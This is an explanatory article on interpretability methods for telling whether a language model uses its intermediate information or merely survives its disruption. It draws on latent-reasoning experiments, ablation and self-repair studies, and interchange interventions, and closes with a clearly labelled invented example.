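# Robustness to perturbation versus reliance on specific content in fine-tuned language models

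## What is the difference between using information and surviving its disruption?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Between the prompt and the answer, it produces intermediate information that the answer doesn't show, such as lists of numbers inside the network, the outputs of single components and, in many models, reasoning in words. To find out what a piece of this information does, researchers often damage it and see whether the answer changes. The model often still answers correctly, and this result is hard to interpret. It is even harder to interpret in fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further after the general training, because fine-tuning can change both what information a model uses and how well it performs when some is missing.

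An experiment in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai et al., 2026) shows the problem. It used small models that do part of their reasoning in latent thoughts, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that replace written reasoning steps. One of these models, built from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, answered two-choice logic puzzles from a test set called ProsQA. A typical puzzle gives a series of made-up rules, such as "every zumpus is a jompus", and then asks whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. Just before the model answered, the researchers added random noise to the latent vector. The noise was roughly a hundred times as long as the vector, so very little of the original can have survived. Accuracy was 99.40% both with and without the noise.

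The model may ignore the vectors and work out its answer directly from the puzzle, or it may normally use them but have another route to the answer once they are gone. The score is the same in both cases. Cui and colleagues favour the view that the model takes a shortcut around its latent thoughts. In further support, they found that most of the methods they tried kept their ProsQA accuracy with no latent steps at all. This is good evidence that the model does not need the vectors, but it does not show whether the model uses them when they are present.

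### Two properties, four combinations

A model **relies on content** when changing the content of the intermediate information changes its answer in a predictable way. It is **robust to perturbation** when, for whatever reason, damaging that information does little to reduce its performance.

A model's answer is a function of the prompt and the intermediate information. To test for reliance, a researcher replaces the intermediate information with a well-formed alternative that points to a different answer, then checks whether the model gives that answer. To test for robustness, the researcher replaces it with a damaged version that has no usable meaning, then counts how many answers are still correct. The result of one test does not determine the result of the other, so a model can show reliance, robustness, both, or neither.

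| Combination | Change the content | Damage it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and fragile | Outcome follows the change | Performance falls | A cook making an unfamiliar dish. Alter the recipe and the dish changes; smudge the page and the cook is stuck. |
| Uses and robust | Outcome follows the change | Performance holds | A driver following a satnav in her home town. She takes the turnings it gives, but if the screen dies she gets home from memory. |
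| Ignores and robust | No effect | Performance holds | A commuter with the traffic news on who drives the same way whatever the bulletin. Static on the radio makes no difference. |
| Ignores yet fragile | No effect | Performance falls | A web form with a comments box that nobody reads. Any ordinary text will do, but an unsupported symbol crashes the form. |

An experiment that only damages information cannot establish whether a model uses it. A model that still performs well may ignore the information, or it may use it and compensate for the damage. Failure is also ambiguous, because the model may depend on the specific content or may be unable to process damaged input.

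### Hidden states, written reasoning and latent thoughts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to what reaches it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the step as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

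where h_ℓ is the hidden state, the vectors as they stand after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is that layer's contribution. Part of the contribution comes from attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier positions in the text. After the last layer the network converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. The embedding of that token becomes the next input.

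A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in words before its answer. It works through the same loop, with each written step becoming part of the text from which the model continues. But only the chosen token is added to the next input, which leaves out any other information in the hidden state at that position.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that restriction with a method they call Coconut, the one behind the ProsQA model above. In its latent mode the model selects no token. It takes its last hidden state directly as the next input. If latent mode begins after position i, the inputs run

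e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and hᵢ is the last hidden state at position i. Each h in that list is a latent thought. A special marker ends the latent stretch, and the model goes back to words.

Training proceeds in stages, starting with examples whose reasoning is written out in full. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the training objective scores only the remaining words. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective favours thoughts that help predict the later text, rather than pushing them to compress the steps they replaced. So if the question alone is enough to predict that text, training does not force the thoughts to carry any information.

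### The four combinations in real models

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut models from GPT-2, a small, old language model, on either ProsQA or GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. When they removed the latent thoughts, accuracy barely changed on ProsQA, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. A variant trained on a shuffled mix of stages improved on GSM8K without its thoughts, from 30.8% to 39.1%.

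A transplant experiment suggests that the variant does use its latent thoughts, although those scores alone would suggest that it ignores them. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one question, then ran it on another with a different answer, replacing the hidden states at chosen positions with those from the original question. On arithmetic, transplanting the latent thoughts shifted the output towards the original answer more than transplanting any other group of positions, in both the standard model and the variant. On ProsQA, transplanting the thoughts had no such effect. The standard model therefore looks like the cook on arithmetic and something like the commuter on ProsQA. The variant is like the driver, because its thoughts influence the answer when they are present, but it performs well without them.

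A model can use information to varying degrees. When Aswal and colleagues greatly magnified the part of each latent ProsQA thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, answers flipped more often than when they magnified random directions in the same way. So the thoughts can still influence the answer, although thoughts magnified this much are unlike normal ones. Written reasoning tends to influence answers more. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model the reasoning from a different question. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% with written steps but barely changed with latent ones (60.9% to 61.0%).

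A model can ignore what a vector means and still break when someone tampers with it, and this case causes the most trouble in practice. A network's layers learn their weights on the range of values that occur in training. A value far outside that range, called an off-distribution input, goes through the same multiplications as any other and can disrupt every later step, even if the network never used any information from that position.

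Sun and colleagues found an extreme example of this difference in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. A few values in its hidden states are very large, with the largest averaging about 2,557, while the median is 0.2. These large values hardly vary between texts, so they can convey almost nothing about any particular text. Setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their own averages left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. The model needs the large values to stay near their usual size, but it doesn't need any information they carry about the text.

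This kind of fragility differs from model to model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Zeroing the giant values in LLaMA-3.2-3B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to above 18,000, but doing the same in Google's Gemma-3-12B raised it only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no clear indicator of which models would break. Latent thoughts can be fragile in this way too. In a chess model trained for *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), replacing them with random vectors of ordinary length left the share of legal moves at 48%, while replacing them with zeros cut it to 1%.

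Cui and colleagues contrast the resilience of latent thoughts with what happened when they added the same noise to a written reasoning token: the Llama model's ProsQA accuracy fell from 90.60% to 0.40%. ProsQA offers two choices, so a model that had lost its reasoning and simply guessed would score about 50%. A score of 0.40% suggests that the model was no longer producing a valid answer at all, which points to a broken input and leaves open how much of the fall came from lost information. Under the same noise, the GPT-2 version of CoLaR, a method that trains latent states to match averaged representations of the written steps, fell from 77.52% to 46.80%. That is close to chance, which is roughly the result to expect if a model has only lost information.

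### Decodable is not the same as used

A researcher may be able to read the intermediate steps of a calculation off a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use them, so interventions are still needed to test whether it does.

Not necessarily. Take a toy network whose hidden state has two entries, both of which hold the correct answer, and whose output layer computes

y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂

The second entry matches the output on every input, so a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some fact from hidden states, would recover the answer from h₂ without error. Yet changing h₂ to any other value would leave y the same. Real networks have thousands of entries per position and attention heads that copy information freely, so they very likely also contain information that a probe can read but the output doesn't depend on.

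Latent reasoning is a real example. Hao and colleagues looked at which concepts a Coconut model favoured after each latent thought on ProsQA. Probability first spread over several candidate next steps, then concentrated on the ones that lead to the target. They took this as a sign that the model searches many paths at once. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the measurement, and found it again in a control model that never receives its hidden states back as inputs. The control replaces latent thoughts with learned filler tokens that are identical for every question. The pattern can still appear there because attention can carry facts about the puzzle to any later position, including the filler tokens. The control scored 95.4% with its filler tokens and 95.6% without them.

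So the pattern could be read at positions the model did not need. Attention weights call for similar caution, because a head can take in a value from a position without that value affecting the answer. A probe or an attention map can still suggest where to intervene.

### What training adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs by raising the probability of each next token in them. Coconut's staged training is a form of SFT. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, each answer is scored with a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. A program can often score answers in mathematics or chess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a simple scoring rule, with a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

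A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i, a measure of how much better it did than its group, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model samples four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. (These figures divide by four when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by three, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If three answers had been right, each would have received only about +0.58, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are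 rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question about which answer to prefer.

The update then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. It limits the size of each step and penalizes drifting far from a reference model. PPO, an older method, trains an additional network to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

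When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in the response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a pointless one. The reward affects latent thoughts even less directly, because they contain no tokens whose probability it could raise or lower. In Kshirsagar's chess model, the training signal came only from the words after the thoughts. Training can still change the thoughts, since the same weights produce both, but the reward sets no requirement for what the thoughts contain or whether the rest of the network depends on them.

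Suppose a model scores 50% undisturbed and 25% with noise in its latent thoughts, and after RL it scores 60% and 54%. Noise used to reduce its score by half and now reduces it by a tenth. The model may have stopped using its thoughts, or it may use them as before but cope better when they are disrupted. The reward could have produced either change, and these four scores fit both. Transplanting an intact thought from another question could help distinguish them, because the thought should still influence the answer after RL only if the model still uses its thoughts.

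## Why can a model still answer correctly after its intermediate information is damaged?

A model can have at least six reasons for still answering correctly after damage. They differ in what the model was doing before the damage and how it responds afterwards. Each leaves a recognisable sign, but usually not in the answer.

### The information was never read

The simplest possibility is that nothing later in the network uses the vector, just as the output layer of the toy network above multiplied the second entry by zero. In a transformer, attention heads at later positions may give the vector's position almost no attention, or they may read the vector but multiply it by weights that reduce it to nearly zero. A researcher can check for this by replacing the vector with other ordinary values and seeing whether the later hidden states stay the same.

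Intermediate information that a model never reads is probably rare. Aswal and colleagues tested CODI, a method that trains a model to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts. Its accuracy on the ProsQA logic puzzles was 80.0% both with and without the latent thoughts, as expected if the model did not read them. But greatly magnifying the thoughts could still change ProsQA answers in the experiment described earlier, so connections between the thoughts and the answers exist even where their normal effect is too small to matter.

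### A second route was already running

A network may compute the same result in two places. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes an idealised case in which two identical circuits (sets of components that carry out a task) run side by side and an OR operation combines their results. If a researcher removes one circuit, the other still produces the answer.

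Real networks more often add contributions together. A network gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose two routes through the network each add 3 to the right answer's logit lead over the wrong one, for a total lead of 6. If damage removes one route, the lead falls to 3. The model still answers correctly, so a study that reports only accuracy would miss the drop.

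If a second route contributes about as much to the answer after the damage as before, that is a sign that it runs parallel to the damaged one. Removing both routes should then make the model answer incorrectly, even though removing either one alone did not.

### Later components make up for the loss

Later components sometimes change what they do once an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John hands someone a drink, the next name should be "Mary". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. The researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

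Knocking out all three name movers, which normally write the name, reduced the correct name's lead by only 5% because other heads wrote it instead. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the most influence after the knockout and called them backup name mover heads. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, so even in this first example the distinction between a parallel route and a backup is unclear.

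Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers reduced a lead of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also proved that measuring each part of the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A researcher who ablates components one at a time could therefore dismiss a backup as useless.

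The effect also occurs outside GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution.

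In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model showed this compensation despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

#### How much of this is really repair?

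Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text rather than on one narrow task. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning the amount the head itself adds to that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5, and replacing its output with something unrelated lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

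Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely. When a head was ablated, the model could compensate for the loss on one token but hardly at all on another. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

Some of this compensation needs no other component to respond. Before the final readout, a network divides the hidden state by a number S that grows with its length. Removing a head often shortens the hidden state, so the new divisor, S′, is smaller and the remaining contributions count for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the logit as

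Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose a correct token has a logit of 15, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The roughly 2% decrease in the divisor offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost by removing the head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

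Another part of self-repair comes from components that offset the ablated one. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, often lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when the attention layer promoting that answer is ablated. In a simple example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Deleting the first removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3x. The formula above counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, but no component has replaced what was lost, because the first component's net contribution was only 0.3x.

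#### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is generally this kind of opposition. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false questions. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about true or false) to −1 (the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a line:

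E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 components the researchers could test, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Components with negative slopes, which the researchers call counterweights, oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. By contrast, the contribution of a backup that switched on when the signal failed would stay flat and then rise. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

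This is good evidence that apparent repair can be a steady response already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that all repair works this way. The fit covers only the normal range of the signal, and the researchers chose components that write words about truth or falsity. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which is a share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text.

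Both processes may operate together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, that retrieve information from earlier text. The backup heads' overall response grew, while heads that suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so.

Fine-tuning may not be needed for this kind of response. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, even without any intervention. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer could shift its own contribution toward the one removed, most strongly in early layers. The reversal pattern appeared about a fifth of the way through the general training of OLMo 7B, an open model. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads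 there.

In self-repair, whatever the mechanism, later parts of the network contribute more to the original answer after the ablation, or suppress it less. A parallel route would contribute the same amount as before.

### The model works the answer out again from the prompt

When an intermediate result is deleted, the facts used to compute it are still in the prompt. Attention heads in later layers can fetch those facts again, and the network may have enough layers left to repeat the calculation. A model that writes out its reasoning can also redo a damaged step in later words.

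Rushing and Nanda suggest one way this could happen. An early component signals that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do it performs the task and cancels the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head performs the task instead. They found some support for this in GPT-2's name circuit. When they copied the hidden state that the name movers normally receive to the place where the backup heads read theirs, the backup heads began to move names. But they call the idea speculative, and nothing seems to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

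For latent reasoning, some evidence comes from the experiment in which Aswal and colleagues transplanted hidden states from one question into a run on another. They scored each transplant by how much of the original output it restored:

IE = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted

where D measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the original run, with the transplant (patched) or without it (corrupted). A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On ProsQA, transplanting the hidden states at the prompt positions restored much of the original output, while transplanting the latent thoughts restored none of it. So the prompt positions hold enough to produce the answer without help from the thoughts.

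Removing CODI's latent thoughts lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 41.8% to 25.6%, so the thoughts help, but the model could still solve many problems without them. These scores don't show whether the model always works partly from the prompt or does so only when the thoughts are missing.

If the model recomputes a lost result, the result should reappear at a later layer or position. The model should also answer incorrectly if a researcher damages the intermediate information and then blocks access to the prompt. It would still answer correctly if a second route had already computed the result before access was blocked.

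### The damage was too small, or in a direction that doesn't matter

A network can depend on a vector and still tolerate small changes to it. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim gradually rotated hidden states from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then changed sharply. He calls this stable range an activation plateau. Randomly generated vectors had no plateau, and the output began to change as soon as he rotated them.

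One proposed explanation is error correction. Networks seem to store more concepts than a hidden state has dimensions, so concepts overlap and each adds a little noise to others. A network that suppresses this noise would also suppress a small random disturbance, because the disturbance spreads thinly over many concepts. A change concentrated on a few concepts should affect the output at a smaller size.

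Heimersheim at first found that rotating one real hidden state towards another changed the output at smaller angles than rotating it in a random direction. He later wrote that he was less confident in this result, because differences in the comparison directions might explain much of it. The plateaus are also preliminary evidence. The experiment used ten-token snippets in one small model, GPT-2, and he warned that the finding might only mean that this model behaves strangely when given unusual internal values. Other researchers have since seen similar plateaus in larger models, including Llama 3.1-8B, but the cause is still unsettled.

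In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is usually almost perpendicular to any given vector. Adding noise of the same length therefore turns a vector by about 45°, while adding noise a tenth as long turns it by only about 6°. If plateaus in other models are similar, the weaker noise would reveal very little about whether the network uses the vector. A plateau shows up as an answer that holds under light damage and starts to change once the damage passes a threshold.

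The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Heimersheim chose random directions to match the natural spread of GPT-2's hidden states, and found that plain random noise, which ignores that spread, had much less effect. If plain noise doesn't change a model's answers, a poor choice of noise may be part of the reason.

### The information hardly varied between inputs

A network can also depend on a value that is nearly the same for every input. Replacing that value with its average, or with the value from another input, then changes almost nothing. The giant hidden-state values in LLaMA2-7B, described earlier, are an example.

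The same problem can hide information that does matter to a task. Suppose every test sentence repeats one of two names. A component that signals whether a name is repeated will give the same signal every time, so its average output over those sentences still carries that information. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated, which removed the information about duplication but kept the information about grammar.

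A researcher who ablates with averages needs to check what the averaged inputs have in common, because the average can preserve information they share. If the model still answers correctly with replacements drawn from similar inputs but fails with replacements from inputs that lack the shared feature, this suggests the average preserved information the model needed. Failure with zeros alone is weaker evidence, since zeros may be off-distribution.

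### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation have long discussed a version of the same problem. In an example of overdetermination, two marksmen fire at a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. On a simple view of causation, a shot caused the death only if the victim would have lived without it. Neither shot passes this test, although the victim clearly died from being shot. In a related case, preemption, the second marksman fires only if the first misses. The first shot kills the victim but also fails the test, because without it the second marksman would have fired.

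Ablating a component tests whether the model's answer changes without it. The answer can stay the same because a second route was already producing it, or because a dormant backup takes over. Aswal and colleagues describe language models as "causally over-determined" for this reason, and argue that latent thoughts may influence an answer even when removing them leaves it unchanged.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality may help decide which component is responsible. One idea in it is to remove a possible cause while holding other events as they actually were. If the second marksman doesn't fire, as he didn't in reality, removing the first shot saves the victim. Gong and colleagues did something similar in GPT-2. They removed the name movers but made the backup heads their method had identified give the same outputs as in the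 intact model. The right name's lead then fell sharply. Holding outputs fixed wouldn't expose a parallel route, because that route was already contributing to the answer, so a researcher would have to remove both routes.

A correct answer after an ablation is therefore compatible with all six explanations, though the details of an experiment can rule some out. The ProsQA model, for example, stayed accurate under noise a hundred times the magnitude of its latent vector. That noise was too large to count as slight damage, and it would have destroyed any constant value the network needed. The model may still have never read the vector, used another route that was already running, compensated for the loss, or worked out the answer again from the puzzle.

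## Which tests can tell use from resilience?

Noise, zeros and deletion all destroy the content of a latent thought, but each also changes something else, such as the vector's length or the number of positions in the sequence. Running several of these interventions on the same model helps show which change hurt performance.

Kshirsagar ran five such interventions on the chess model, which has four latent thoughts between the board and the move. The table adds a sixth, the interchange intervention, which replaces a thought with a real one from another input.

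| Intervention | What the model receives | What it isolates | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vector | One fixed vector, averaged over real thoughts | Whether differences between inputs matter | The average may be shorter than any real thought |
| Matched noise | A random vector of ordinary length | Whether direction matters when length is normal | The direction may be unlike any in training |
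| Zeros | A vector of zeros | Whether the model tolerates an empty position | Length drops to nothing |
| Removal | No thoughts, and a shorter sequence | Whether the model needs the positions at all | Later text moves forward, and the processing at those positions disappears |
| Removal with length restored | Padding where the thoughts were | Whether the shorter sequence caused the harm | The model attends to padding it normally skips |
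| Interchange intervention | A real thought from another input | Whether the answer follows the content | The thought may contradict the prompt |

Kshirsagar averaged real thoughts from 30 boards outside the test set and put the resulting vector in all four positions. This removes every difference between boards, but an average can be shorter than the vectors that went into it. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71, and a hundred mutually perpendicular ones have an average of length 0.1. Researchers should therefore check the length of an average before treating it as a normal input.

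Kshirsagar replaced the thought with matched noise, a new random direction at each position scaled to the length of the average vector. Adding noise of the same length to the thought is a weaker test, because the sum still contains the whole original vector and later layers may be able to recover it.

### Lost information or a broken input?

Replacing a thought with zeros removes its content, but it may also give the model an off-distribution input, so a fall in accuracy could have either cause. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, so there is no reason to treat it as neutral. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, classes zeroing as off-distribution by construction.

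Kshirsagar replaced the thoughts with padding, filler tokens that bring sequences to equal length, to check whether removing the thoughts did harm merely by shortening the sequence. The model did worse with padding than with plain removal, even though padding restored the original length. Training normally hides padding from attention, so the model had probably never learned to attend to it, and the test could not isolate the effect of length.

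Noise can also break a model's internal processing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted prompts either by adding strong random noise to the embeddings of key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored parts of the clean run to see which ones brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the largest effect of restoring MLP layers was two to five times as high after noise as after a word swap, so the type of corruption changed which layers appeared to matter for the same task.

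Zhang and Nanda found a possible cause in GPT-2 small's name circuit. On ordinary sentences, the name mover heads gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. A word swap kept this pattern and only reversed the names' roles, but noise split the heads' attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. They then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers. After a word swap, this brought back the correct name's full lead (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but after noise it brought back only half (0.49). The noise seems to have disrupted how the heads work as well as removing the names. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, but they extend the concern to any intervention that gives a network inputs that didn't occur in training, including ablation.

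An off-distribution input can also produce a false success. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a toy network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural A inputs score 0.25 or 0.5, and natural B inputs score 0. The researchers subtracted the average B state from the average A state and added the result to the hidden state of a B input. The score rose to 0.5, as if the network had recognised an A by its normal method. But the whole 0.5 came from a pathway that the intervention had switched on, through a unit that stays at zero on every natural input.

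Using real vectors from other inputs reduces the risk of creating hidden states outside the natural range, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a class of hidden states fills a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal value of a state at the right edge with the vertical value of a state at the top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than any state in the class, even though both values came from real states. Grant and colleagues prove that partial transplants like this will eventually leave the natural range for almost any shape of region. Replacing the whole vector keeps the vector itself within the range, but the model may never have processed that vector with the new prompt.

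Some of these departures don't matter. If later weights multiply the unusual part of a vector by zero, that part can't affect the answer. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves hidden states from their natural range and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

### An intervention that predicts the answer

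With noise, a researcher can predict only that performance will fall. With an interchange intervention, she can also predict which answer should appear instead.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that a location L in the network holds the sum of the first two. She runs the network on the donor input (4, 5, 6) and saves the vector at L. She then runs it on the recipient input (1, 2, 3), but replaces the vector at L with the saved one. If she is right, the network should now compute

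(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

The recipient's normal answer is 6 and the donor's is 15. An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis, and a broken network would rarely produce it by accident. An answer of 6 means the transplant had no visible effect, while 15 suggests that the vector contained the donor's whole total.

The **donor-following rate** is the share of such transplants that produce the predicted answer:

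donor-following rate = (transplants that produce the donor-implied answer) / (all transplants)

The donor-implied answer follows from combining the donor's information with the rest of the recipient's input, so it may differ from the donor's own answer. The test should count only pairs in which the donor-implied answer differs from the recipient's normal answer. Otherwise, a model that ignored the transplant would get credit for repeating its normal answer.

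This measure is closely related to interchange-intervention accuracy, a measure from research on causal abstraction. A causal abstraction is a simple algorithm whose steps correspond to parts of a network, so changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching part. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of transplants after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses it as a graded score because a perfect match is unlikely in a network trained on a complex task.

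A network can get every answer right and still score below 100% on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a network answers all four possible inputs correctly. Testing two intermediate steps on each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs takes 32 transplants. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%.

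Interchange-intervention accuracy includes transplants that should leave the answer unchanged. If half the donors in a two-choice task imply the same answer as the recipient, a model that ignores every transplant scores 50%. Its donor-following rate would be zero, so that rate is easier to interpret when testing whether the model uses the information at all.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes such a test on a latent reasoning model. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, so a model that used a state transplanted from the other problem, the donor, would give the donor's answer. When they transplanted the state at the marker that opens the latent stretch, the model changed its answer in 98.7% of cases and gave the donor's in 90.1%. At the second latent thought, it changed its answer in 91.0% of cases and gave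 the donor's in 71.5%, so about a fifth of the transplants produced an answer that belonged to neither problem. Counting only changed answers would have treated those cases as evidence that the model followed the content. At the fifth thought, the model gave the donor's answer in 0.5% of cases, so testing a single position could have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

The choice of donor determines which information the test can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The donor "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while an Italian translation of the prompt changes only the language. Zhang and Nanda missed most of GPT-2's three name movers when they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name. When they corrupted the first mention and the other name instead, almost every method they tried found all three.

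### Three invented models

In this invented example, three models each answer 200 problems. Every problem gives three numbers and asks for the last digit of their sum, so there are ten possible answers. Each model produces a latent thought that should contain the sum of the first two numbers.

The models are named after the everyday examples given earlier. Cook uses the thought and has no other way to get the answer. Driver uses the thought when the thought looks like a sum, but adds the numbers again from the prompt when the thought looks like nonsense. Commuter always works from the prompt and ignores the thought.

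| Model | Right, undisturbed | Right, with matched noise | Donor-implied answer after transplant | Original right answer after transplant | Any other answer after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 180 | 24 | 168 | 8 | 24 |
| Driver | 180 | 174 | 158 | 24 | 18 |
| Commuter | 180 | 174 | 3 | 175 | 22 |

Noise distinguishes Cook, which drops almost to the 20 right answers expected from guessing. But it doesn't distinguish Driver from Commuter, because both get 174 right, a retention ratio of 174/180, or 0.97. More noise trials would only measure that ratio more precisely.

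Transplanting a thought from a donor into a recipient can tell use from resilience. The donor-following rate is 84% for Cook, 79% for Driver and 1.5% for Commuter. Driver recovers from noise because noise doesn't resemble a sum. It doesn't recover from a transplant because the donor's thought does resemble one, so Driver uses it and adds the recipient's third number.

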